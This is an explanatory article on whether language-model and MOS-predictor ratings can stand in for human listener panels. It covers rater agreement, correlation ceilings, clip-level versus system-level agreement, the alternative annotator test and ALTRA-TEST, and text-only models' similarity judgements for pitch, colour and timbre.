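# Machine ratings as a proxy for human perception: when language-model judgements can replace panels of listeners

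## What a listener panel measures and how a model could stand in for it

Researchers have to ask people how natural a synthetic voice sounds, how bright a flute note is or how pleasant a made-up word seems, because no instrument measures these responses. They usually use a panel, a group of people who all rate the same items (clips, words, images or instrument notes), and average the ratings of each item. Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers and engineers increasingly ask a language model for the ratings instead. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies, and some versions also accept recorded sound. Whether its ratings can replace a panel's depends on what the panel measures and how precisely.

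### What twenty ratings estimate

Suppose twenty people hear one clip of synthetic speech and rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. Two of them choose 2, six choose 3, eight choose 4 and four choose 5, so the mean is 3.7. The experimenter usually wants to know the average rating that everyone who might have taken part would give, and 3.7 is an estimate of that. The ratings have a standard deviation of 0.92, which puts the standard error of the mean at about 0.21, so another twenty people could easily give a mean of 3.5 or 4.0.

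The mean rating doesn't show how much the listeners disagreed. Twenty ratings of 3 average to 3, and so do ten 1s and ten 5s. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning-based MOS Prediction Networks* (2022) describes this in a collection of English clips with eight ratings each, where the same round average could come from full agreement or sharp disagreement. The mean also doesn't show who gave the ratings. According to *MOS-Bias* (2026), male listeners in BVCC, a widely used speech dataset, gave consistently higher ratings than female listeners, whatever the speaker's gender, so the mean is closer to the ratings of whichever group had more listeners.

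A clip's score also depends on the other clips in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) cites a re-run of a 2013 contest between speech synthesisers, in which three of the old systems scored a full point lower when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order. For reasons like this, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) warns reviewers against comparing average scores from separate listening tests. The warning applies to machine ratings too. A model that scores one clip at a time can't take the other clips into account, so its score may differ from the panel's average by a point because of the mix of clips in the test.

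### Scales and forced choices

Telephone engineers commonly use five-point scales of this sort. The standard reference is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Listeners choose among bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, the experimenter codes the answers as 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS).

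Other scales measure how well a word fits a sound. In *Timbre Semantic Associations Vary Both Between and Within Instruments*, Reymore, Noble and colleagues (2023) played 24 single notes from eight orchestral instruments to 540 people online. The listeners rated each note on 20 scales, from 1 (the word does not describe the sound at all) to 5 (it describes the sound extremely well). A low cello note averaged 4.76 on "deep, thick, heavy", with a standard deviation of 0.64, so most people must have chosen 5. The highest-rated note on "brassy, metallic" was a low trombone note, which averaged 2.96 with a standard deviation of 1.49. Listeners picking numbers at random would have produced nearly the same figures (3.00 and 1.41). All 24 averages on the brassy scale fell between 2.21 and 2.96. A model could do badly on that scale simply because the notes' averages hardly differ.

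In a forced choice, listeners hear two clips and must pick one, for example the more natural. They don't need to agree on what a rating of 4 means, and Cooper and colleagues note that such comparisons can reveal finer differences than opinion scores do. But comparing every pair takes many trials, since twenty clips make 190 pairs. The results also only rank the clips, so the winner of a pair may still sound bad.

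### Agreement, correlation and error

Before comparing a model with a panel, it helps to know how much the panel's members agree with each other. The most common general measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of the average disagreement between ratings of the same item to the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters never differ on an item, and 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. It can be used with missing ratings and any number of raters.

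Alpha depends on how heavily each kind of mismatch is weighted. For one dataset with four observers and twelve items, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when all mismatches count equally, 0.815 when the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale. Readers therefore need to know which version a study used. Alpha can fall because the raters disagree or because the items are too alike to tell apart, as with the brassy notes.

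Most studies compare a model with a panel by reporting a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores are to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation, so a model that scores every clip exactly one point above the panel has a perfect correlation of 1 but an average error of one point.

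*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 listeners' ratings of Japanese recordings, both undamaged and damaged with clipping, noise and heavy compression, with the output of six programs that predict opinion scores. One program, DNSMOS, scored the undamaged speech and all six kinds of damaged speech higher than the listeners did, by 1.2 points on average. It gave heavily clipped speech 2.55, while the listeners gave it 1.12. Yet of the six programs, DNSMOS had the highest rank correlation with the listeners over individual clips, 0.82.

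A program can just as easily score close to the listeners' averages without distinguishing one clip from another. In the English clips with eight ratings each, 76% of the averages lay between 2 and 4.125, so a program that always answered 3 would come within 1.125 points on at least three quarters of them. Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, found the same problem in AI scores for students' written answers and recommends using several measures together. One useful pair is the average signed difference between human and machine scores, which shows whether the machine rates higher or lower on average, and the range that contains 95% of those differences.

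Which measure matters depends on the decision. Someone picking the best of ten voices needs the order of the ratings, while someone discarding every clip below 3 needs their level.

### The ceiling

Even a flawless model would not reach a correlation of 1 with a panel, because the panel's averages contain random error.

Treat each rating as the sum of two parts: the item's true value, meaning the average over everyone who might rate it, and the listener's own deviation from that value. Assume that deviations are independent between listeners. Let T be the variance of the true values across items, and E the variance of the deviations. Two listeners' ratings have only the true value in common, so the correlation between them is

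r = T / (T + E).

Averaging over n listeners leaves T alone and divides E by n. The correlation between the averages of two separate panels of n people, which is the panel's reliability, is therefore

R = T / (T + E/n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

The right-hand version is the Spearman-Brown formula, which needs only the panel's size and the average correlation between two raters. A perfect predictor would output the true value of every item. Its variance would be T, as would its covariance with the panel average, which has variance T + E/n. The correlation between them would therefore be T / √(T·(T + E/n)) = √R, which is the ceiling. *SCRIBE* (2026), for example, computes the ceiling this way.

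The table below assumes an average correlation of 0.20 between raters. Its last column shows what a good but imperfect model would score if its ratings correlated at 0.80 with the true values.

| Panel size | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

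The same model can have a correlation of 0.60 with a panel of five listeners and 0.73 with a panel of twenty. A correlation of 0.70 is close to the best possible with the panel of five but well short of it with the panel of twenty.

The ceiling varies by scale as well as by panel size. In *ParsVoice* (2025), a Persian speech corpus with about seven listeners per item, reliability was 0.819 for MOS and 0.591 for SMOS, the usual label for judged speaker similarity, which gives ceilings of 0.90 and 0.77. A larger panel can still have a lower ceiling if the items are harder to separate. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) split the raters of several datasets into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. The halves correlated at 0.80 in BVCC, which has eight ratings per clip, but at only 0.30 in SOMOS, another speech set with about eighteen. Using the Spearman-Brown formula to go from half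 a panel to a whole one gives ceilings of roughly 0.94 for BVCC and 0.68 for SOMOS.

Cumlin's main contribution is a ceiling for data in which some clips have more ratings than others and some provoke more disagreement. The method estimates the noise in each clip's average separately and subtracts the typical amount from the variance of the averages. The remaining variance, divided by the total, replaces R. Cumlin advises at least 50 items and three ratings of each, which rules out some existing data because *MOS-Bench* (2024) found speech datasets in which certain clips had a single rating.

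Comparing a low correlation with its ceiling helps show why it is low. Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, another program that predicts opinion scores, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. Its correlation was 0.873 over all clips, against a ceiling of 0.954, but only 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.701. Noisy ratings explain part of that drop, but the program's correlation also fell from 92% of the ceiling to 56%.

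Some papers calculate the ceiling without taking the square root of the reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), for example, treats the reliability itself as the upper bound. For the panel of five above, that convention gives 0.56 instead of 0.75, so a model that scored between the two would wrongly appear to beat the ceiling. A ceiling can also be much higher than what one human rater achieves. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of each language learner's speech. The ceiling was 0.99, while one trained rater correlated with the consensus at about 0.62. A model at 0.75 would do better than that rater but still miss much of what the 80 agree on.

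### Single clips and whole systems

Engineers often care less about any one clip than about which speech synthesiser is better, so they average the ratings of many clips from each. A model's agreement with listeners can differ greatly between single clips and these averages. In this invented example, three synthesisers produce three clips each.

| Synthesiser | Panel's averages for its clips | Model's scores for the same clips | Panel, all clips | Model, all clips |
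|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.4, 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 | 3.8, 3.4, 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.6, 4.0, 4.4 | 4.4, 4.0, 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The system-level correlation is 1. Over the nine clips it is 0.61, and within each synthesiser it is −1, so the model ranks each synthesiser's clips in reverse order. Someone could rely on this model to choose a synthesiser, but not to choose the best take from synthesiser B, because the model rates that take lowest of B's takes.

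Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, collected naturalness ratings for about 4,000 clips of accented English and compared them with scores from UTMOS, a 2022 predictor. The correlation was 0.65 across clips and 0.96 across system averages. Part of the reason is that each clip had about five listener ratings, while each system's average pooled several hundred, so the ceiling on the correlation is much higher for systems. Averaging also cancels the predictor's errors on single clips, provided they are not all in one direction.

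A high system-level correlation can be misleading when systems are close in quality. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) compares predictors with listener panels on speech enhancement systems, which clean up noisy recordings. For every pair of systems, it checks whether the predictor and the panel match on which system is better or whether the two tie. Two predictors with a system-level rank correlation of 0.90 matched the panel on only 62% and 66% of pairs, though the uncertainty is wide because that dataset had only five systems, and so ten pairs. With 23 systems, the best predictor reached a correlation of 0.94 and still differed from the panel on about 23% of pairs.

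### Kinds of machine rater

Machine ratings come from three different sources. One is a text-only model, which receives a name, a spelling or a description ("a low note on a trombone") but never the sound. People can also rate sounds without hearing them. In an earlier study that Reymore and colleagues mention, participants rated the imagined sounds of 34 instruments on the same 20 scales. But a text-only model must give the same answer for two recordings that share a description, however different they sound, so at best it estimates the typical rating for a category.

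An audio model is a language model that takes a recording and a written question as input. It can in principle tell two trombone notes apart, and the experimenter can ask it about any quality that has a name. However, its answer may not depend on the sound, since the model may also draw on what people have written about trombones.

A MOS predictor, such as UTMOS or DNSMOS, is a network trained on recordings and their listener scores to score new recordings; it is not a language model. Its score estimates only what those listeners were asked to rate. Cooper and colleagues ask authors to call the result "predicted MOS" because no listener gave that score. The ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* likewise separates listening-test scores from model scores. Predictors can also perform poorly on data unlike their training data. In the comparisons by Kusunoki and colleagues, UTMOS agreed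 with the panel on 73% of system pairs in one dataset and 9% in the other. Further training on 300 clips from the second dataset raised the 9% to 88% when those clips could include the systems and speakers under test, and to 64% when they could not.

### What each use requires

The least demanding use is screening, in which machine ratings decide which items or hypotheses go to people. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 invented words and can afford to test 100. The model only has to place promising words near the top, so the relevant evidence is rank correlation, which a constant shift in the ratings doesn't affect. Because people rate the chosen words afterwards, a false positive wastes only a little money, but a false negative is more serious because the panel never hears the rejected word. To check for such errors, the researcher can also send the panel a few randomly chosen rejects.

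A researcher who adds machine ratings to a human set needs to know the model's absolute error, preferably from clips that both have rated. If people have rated 200 clips and a model rates another 1,800, a one-point shift between the two sources biases any average over them. Statistical methods can use the human sample to correct the machine ratings. The number of listeners a model can match depends on how well the listeners agree. If their ratings correlate at 0.20 with one another, a model that correlates at 0.80 with the true values matches the average of about seven listeners, which has a reliability of 0.64 and therefore also correlates at 0.80 with the true values. An eighth listener would improve that average because their errors would partly cancel the others', whereas a second query to the same model mostly repeats the first one's errors.

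When a model replaces a listener panel, nobody collects human ratings, so no later data will expose a mistake. Evidence that the model can stand in for the panel has to be gathered beforehand, on the same kind of item, the same scale and the same population of listeners, and at the level (clip or system) where someone will make the decision. Scoring the model against the panel's verdict is not enough. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority, so readers cannot tell whether a model's score is good unless they know how well a person would do. Formal replacement tests therefore compare the model with human raters on the same items.

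Omar and colleagues also distinguish studies of the signal raters share from studies of how raters disagree. A model that returns one number per clip might be enough for the first kind. For the second, it would also have to reproduce the spread of ratings, including differences between groups of listeners, and a high correlation with the mean rating is no evidence that it can.

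## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

A model's correlation with a panel's average rating doesn't show, by itself, whether the model agrees with the panel as well as a typical listener does. For example, if twenty listeners' ratings of some synthetic voices correlate at 0.20 with one another, a single listener's ratings would correlate at only about 0.41 with the average of the other nineteen. A model with a seemingly poor correlation of 0.45 with the panel's average would then be slightly closer to the panel than a typical member is.

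Accuracy against the majority's answer has the same defect. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried six language models on ten datasets. In a task with sixteen possible answers, GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of items and passed their test for replacing a rater. When picking the better of two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items and failed. Two people agreed 33% of the time on the first task and 66% on the second. The failure may also be partly due to sample size, since each rater had judged only about 80 conversations. Correlation was no better a guide. A smaller version of GPT-4o passed on ratings of prompt quality with a correlation of 0.46, while GPT-4o failed on ratings of text summaries with 0.54.

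### Counting the people a model is worth

An early way around this was to express a model's quality as a number of people. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, called this the "number needed to beat" and calculated it for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The study used four sets of published ratings of English words, covering how concrete a word is, how positive it is, how closely two uses of an ambiguous word are related, and how much a word's sound resembles its meaning (iconicity).

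Trott recruited new participants and gave each of them one list of roughly 50 to 84 items, so that about ten people or more rated exactly the same list. Trott then averaged the ratings of random groups of one, two, three or more participants and correlated the averages with the published ratings, and did the same with GPT-4's ratings of that list. The number needed to beat is the group size at which the human averages reach GPT-4's correlation. It was above 1 on all four datasets, so GPT-4 did better than a typical single person, but on some it was as low as 2.

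The comparison was fairly strict on GPT-4, because Trott dropped participants whose ratings correlated below 0.1 with the published ones. However, GPT-4's training data might have included the published ratings, which would have biased the comparison in its favor. Trott found no sign of this in earlier checks, and the iconicity ratings came out in 2023, after that version's training data ended. Averaging GPT-4's ratings with human ones worked better than using either alone.

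The number also depends on how well the raters agree, as the previous section noted. Write q for the model's correlation with the items' true values and r for the average correlation between two raters. Setting the reliability of an n-person panel equal to q² and solving for n gives

n = q²(1 − r) / (r(1 − q²)).

For a model with q = 0.80, the earlier figure of about seven listeners at r = 0.20 falls to about two at r = 0.50 and rises to about 34 at r = 0.05. A value of 2 may therefore mean that the model is weak or that people agree well on the task, so comparing values across tasks is little help in judging which task the model does better. The figure also comes with no rule for how many people is enough.

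### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon and colleagues built a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace a human rater. It requires at least three people who have rated the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. In an invented example, three listeners and a model rate 100 clips from 1 to 5.

1. Leave out one listener, Ana. For each clip, measure how far Ana's rating lies from the other two, and how far the model's does. If the other two gave 3 and 4, the model gave 4 and Ana gave 2, the root-mean-square distances are 0.71 for the model and 1.58 for Ana, so the model wins that clip. (For labels instead of numbers, the measure is the share of the other raters who chose the same label.)
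2. Count the clips. Say the model is closer on 38, Ana is closer on 30, and they tie on 32. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good on 70% of clips and Ana on 62%.
3. Allow for cost. A model is much cheaper than a person, so the researcher subtracts a margin, ε, from Ana's figure. With ε = 0.1 the model has to beat 52%, and by more than chance would explain. A paired t-test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.016, meaning that a model that only just failed to beat 52% would do this well about 1.6% of the time.
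4. Put Ana back, leave out the next listener, and repeat, which gives one p-value per listener.
5. Correct for running several tests, since each extra test is another chance of a lucky win. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure sorts the m p-values and compares the i-th smallest with (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For three listeners the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.016 and 0.20, the model wins against two listeners.
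6. Compute the winning rate, the share of listeners the model wins against. Here it is 0.67. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The correction makes the result for one listener depend on the other listeners' p-values. If the other two p-values had been 0.20 and 0.30, Ana's 0.016 would have been the smallest and would have exceeded its threshold of 0.009.

The test's result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. On their ten datasets, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly none passed with one below 0.05. With 100 clips, a model exactly as good as Ana would usually fail at a margin of 0.1, because the expected t-statistic is only about 1.2, but would usually pass at 0.2. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can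 therefore largely determine whether the model passes.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt, but often on only part of the task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on the colour scales but struggled with the shape scales, such as asymmetry. I expect the same with sound, where a model's pass on brightness would be no evidence that it can rate roughness.

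The test can pass a poor model when nearly all the human ratings are the same. Experts rating the factual consistency of summaries gave 89% of them a 5. A model that always answers 5 ties with people on most items and passes. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed on that scale, although its correlation with the experts over all four scales was only 0.12. It was the only model that gave 5 nearly as often as they did. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also describe a version that replaces ratings with ranks, for researchers who need only the order of the clips.

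### Swapping one rating in three

Leaving out one rater works only if each rater has covered a good share of the items. Online listening tests often don't meet this condition, since hundreds of people may each rate a few clips. Omar and colleagues released ALTRA-TEST for this case in November 2026. It uses only the set of ratings each item received, not who gave them.

The procedure draws items at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the dataset. For each drawn item, it picks three human ratings at random and makes a copy in which the model's rating replaces one of them. It then computes Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement measure from the previous section, for the all-human ratings (R_h) and the mixed ratings (R_m). Omar and colleagues repeat this 300 times on real data, which shows how much R_m − R_h varies with the choice of items and raters.

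The model may lower agreement a little. The margin is

ε = c · (k_c / k) · (1 − R_h),

where k is the number of ratings per item, k_c is the number for which the researcher chose c, and c is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the researcher will accept. With c = 0.1, three ratings per item (k = k_c = 3) and human agreement of 0.30, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.70 = 0.07. The mixed ratings may then have an agreement as low as 0.23. The model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because a pass means the model is worse than the standard by no more than the margin.

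In the mixed set, two of every three pairs of ratings include the model. If the model uses each point of the scale as often as people do, the paper's formulas imply that swapping it in changes agreement by two thirds of (A − R_h), where A is the model's chance-corrected agreement with one person. A model that answers at random has A = 0, so it lowers agreement by two thirds of R_h. The table uses this result to show how demanding the test is at several levels of human agreement, with c = 0.1 and three ratings per item.

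| Human agreement | Margin | Loss from a random model | Lowest model–person agreement inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.600 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.540 |
| 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.067 | −0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.033 | −0.093 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.007 | −0.139 |

If human raters agree with each other at 0.30, the model must agree with them at about 0.20 or better to be within the margin. Once agreement among the raters is 0.10 or lower, even a model whose ratings don't depend on the items falls within it.

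### What the simulations found

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew which of four labels was correct for each item. Six simulated people and one simulated model each gave the correct label with a set probability and otherwise drew a label at random. A good test should pass models that are more accurate than the people and fail those that are less accurate.

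With 200 items and c = 0.1, the more accurate models passed 98% of the time and the less accurate ones about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models still passed 88% of the time, hence the advice to use about 100 items. On tasks with only two possible answers, they passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a forced choice between two clips needs more items than a five-point scale. On the same simulated data, ALTRA-TEST passed more of the better models than the alternative annotator test did at any given rate of false passes.

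The simulations also covered people who hardly agree with each other. A model that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs below that. By the arithmetic in the table, the break-even point with unlimited items is about 0.13, so a random model could pass on a very large dataset at slightly higher agreement than the simulations suggest. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A model that always gave the most common label passed less often than the random one, at most 32% of the time and only when human agreement was near zero, so the problem with the summaries that nearly all scored 5 is much less serious here.

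### What happened on real ratings

The real data were 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, each on the kinds of input it accepts, giving 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before it answers, 71 pairs passed (35%). With each model's best prompt out of up to five, 95 passed (47%). I would rely on the lower figure, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

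Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the prompt. All eleven text models passed on predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. None passed on rating how lonely the writer of a text seemed, although human agreement on that rating was 0.90, the highest of any dataset. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and the strongest open model, Gemma 3 12B, passed on 8 of 17.

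One image dataset came with independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. People were right 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for naming the object in a picture. The result doesn't carry over directly to ratings of how pleasant a sound is, because those have no correct answer to check against.

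The alternative annotator test could be run on nine of the datasets. It gave the same verdict as ALTRA-TEST in 68 of 94 cases, and the disagreements went both ways. On detecting irony, nine models passed ALTRA-TEST and none passed the alternative annotator test. On judging whether chatbot conversations were safe, four passed ALTRA-TEST and nine passed the alternative annotator test. Anyone reporting that a model "passed a replacement test" therefore needs to specify which test, and with what margin.

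A pass also means less than the word "replace" suggests, because both tests compare the model with one typical rater. If listeners' ratings correlate with each other at 0.20, a model no better than one listener will pass ALTRA-TEST given enough clips, but a researcher who then replaces a panel of twenty with that model reduces the correlation with the true values from 0.91 to 0.45. Calderon and colleagues write that after a pass researchers can rely on the model's annotations with confidence. That seems right to me if the model replaces one rating per item, but not if it replaces the average of twenty. Many models that pass are better than one person, since swapping in the model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. But a pass doesn't show how much better the model is, so the number needed to beat is still useful.

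### The two speech datasets

Two of the 20 datasets were of speech, and people hardly agreed on either. In SOMOS, which the previous section used for its ceilings, listeners rated the quality of synthetic speech from 1 to 5, and their agreement was 0.05. In TTS-Preference, fifteen listeners chose the more natural of two synthetic clips, and their agreement was 0.01.

All seven audio models (three Gemini models, two GPT audio models and two small open Qwen models) passed on SOMOS with their best prompts. Six of them also passed the alternative annotator test on the same clips, with winning rates from 0.58 to 1.00. These results don't show that the models can replace listeners. When human agreement is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, and a model that ignored the audio would lower agreement by only about 0.03. Around that level of agreement, the simulated random model passed in anywhere from about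 a tenth of runs to most of them.

TTS-Preference is a more extreme case, because a coin toss would have agreed with these listeners nearly as well as another listener did. The margin is 0.099, so the mixed ratings could have an agreement of −0.09 and still be inside it. With each model's best prompt, their average agreement ranged from −0.04 to 0.03. An average inside the margin isn't enough to pass, because the 95% rule also has to hold. At least one model failed with three ratings per item and passed with ten.

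SOMOS can still be useful even though single listeners agree little, because its averaged ratings contain a signal that a model could predict. If two listeners' ratings correlate at about 0.05, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average over eighteen listeners a reliability of 0.49. That puts the ceiling on a model's correlation with the average at 0.70, close to the 0.68 implied by Cumlin's split halves. Correlating the model with the full averages and comparing the result with this ceiling is a better way to detect the signal than swapping one rating in three. For TTS-Preference, the same calculation gives fifteen listeners a reliability of only about 0.13, so even their combined vote is mostly noise, and I don't see how anyone could validate a model on it without many more listeners per pair.

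### Groups of raters and the spread of ratings

ALTRA-TEST pools ratings from all human raters, so larger groups have more influence on the result. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups that disagreed about the correct labels. When one group was much larger, a model that followed it often passed, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely did, even if it reproduced that group's opinions more accurately than the group's own members did.

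They propose running the test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, with the raters sorted into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test used all the raters: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

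I'm not sure how much to make of the Latinx result. The models failed narrowly, and the 22 Latinx raters agreed with each other at 0.25, the most of any group. By the arithmetic above, a model has to agree with a typical Latinx rater at about 0.14 to stay inside the margin, but with a typical White rater at about 0.01, because White raters agreed with each other at only 0.14. The models may have predicted the Latinx raters' judgements poorly, or they may only have faced a harder test. And with 13 tests, a model as good as a typical person in every group still has a fair chance of failing one.

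The other variant, the equivalence version, is for studies of how people differ. A model that always gives the average opinion raises agreement and passes the ordinary test, but it hides the disagreement being studied. In the equivalence version, a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. This version needs many more items. Omar and colleagues simulated models exactly as accurate as the people, with c set at 0.125, and these passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure on 300 clips is therefore close to uninformative, since a model exactly as accurate as a listener would fail about half the time. Neither variant compares the spread of a model's answers to one item with the spread among people, because the model gives a single rating per item. Omar and colleagues leave that comparison for later work.

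### Errors that people and the model share

All of these methods use human ratings as the standard, so if the model makes the same mistake as most listeners, the methods can't detect it and the model looks good.

Omar and colleagues simulated a mild version of this. They chose one wrong label for each item in advance, and raters who made a mistake picked that label half the time. When both the people and the model did this, less accurate models still passed only 2% of the time, and more accurate ones always passed. When only the people did it, the pass rate of the more accurate models fell to 91%, because a model that avoids a common mistake agrees less with the people who make it. These results are only partly reassuring, because most raters in the simulation still gave the correct label for most items. If the majority were wrong, the tests would favour a model that was wrong in the same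 way.

Shared errors are also likely in practice, since language models learn from what people write. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) gave models news headlines that tend to bring out bias in people, and the models' answers often showed the same biases.

A model that shares the listeners' prejudices would pass every test in this section. That is fine if a researcher wants to know what these particular listeners think of a voice, because their prejudices are part of the answer. It is a problem when the ratings are used to measure something else. Suppose listeners rate a foreign accent as less clear than it is, and the researcher uses the ratings to decide which voice people will understand over a bad phone line. A model with the same prejudice would pass, and the mistake would go into the product. The researcher could catch it by having people write down what they hear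 and counting the errors. A panel can also be unrepresentative of the public, for example with far more men than women. A model that matches such a panel passes too, and revealing the problem takes ratings from the people who were missing, since more ratings from the same people won't show it.

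## Text-only models rating sounds, colours and tastes they know by description

None of the replacement tests requires a model to receive the sound, colour or taste it rates. A language model given only the words "a low note on a cello" can still answer 5 for "deep", and listeners may well give the same rating. How often the ratings match depends heavily on which quality is being rated. In the first broad test, models agreed closely with people about which musical notes sound alike, but much less closely about which instruments do.

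### Similarity ratings in six domains

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compared human similarity ratings with those of three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated how similar two items were on a scale from 0 to 1. People had seen, heard or tasted the items, but the models got only a label, such as a frequency in hertz or a hex code (the six-character code for a web colour, such as #FF0000 for pure red). Each prompt described the task, listed three example pairs with their human similarity scores, and ended with a new pair. Each model rated every pair ten times, and Marjieh and colleagues correlated the averages with the human data.

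| Quality | Items (pairs of different items) | Label the model received | Human data first appeared | Correlation of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones (300) | Frequency | New | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones (28) | Decibels | 1978 | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours (91) | Hex code | 1954 | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded sounds (120) | Phonetic symbol | New | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
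| Taste | 10 flavours (45) | Name | 1999 | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments (66) | Name | 2018 | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

The figures in the last column are slightly too high, because they come from the best of three models for each quality, chosen after the fact. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow for most purposes. The interval for timbre, 0.40 to 0.44, comes from resampling the model's ten answers, so it covers the randomness in those answers but not the choice of twelve instruments. Treating the 66 instrument pairs as a random sample gives an interval of about 0.20 to 0.60, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because each instrument appears in eleven pairs.

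Marjieh and colleagues ran extra checks on colour, where GPT-4 could also receive pictures. With images of the two colours, agreement was 0.77, slightly lower than with hex codes, but the comparison is uneven because the image prompts had no examples and GPT-4 answered only once per pair. With the nearest standard colour name ("amber", "azure") in place of the code, agreement was 0.79. GPT-4 therefore didn't need the exact code, but it may still have relied on numbers, since web pages list a code for every one of these names. Lists of words that 17 people had associated with each colour are a cleaner check, and with these agreement fell to 0.53.

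### The pitch spiral

The result for pitch is the best known, partly because of the shape it produced. Frequency doubles with each octave, and Western music divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones. As *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) explains, music psychologists describe pitch by its height and its class. Height rises steadily with frequency, and class is the note's place in the repeating cycle of twelve (C, C sharp, D and so on). Notes an octave apart share a class and sound similar to people. A spiral staircase captures both properties if each full turn is an octave, because every C then sits directly above the C below it.

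Marjieh and colleagues used 25 tones covering two octaves upwards from middle C, and averaged the similarity ratings of all pairs the same number of semitones apart. For both people and models, similarity fell as the notes moved apart but jumped at 12 semitones, or one octave. The researchers then applied multidimensional scaling to GPT-3's averaged ratings, a method that places items as points so that similar items lie close together. The points formed a spiral with one turn per octave.

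The spiral adds little to the jump at 12 semitones, because averaging over all pairs at the same distance makes any resulting curve regular. The jump shows that a model can reproduce the octave effect without ever receiving a sound, but it is less clear how. The prompt gives both frequencies, so the model could have calculated their ratio, which is about 2 for 523 and 262. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs with that ratio.

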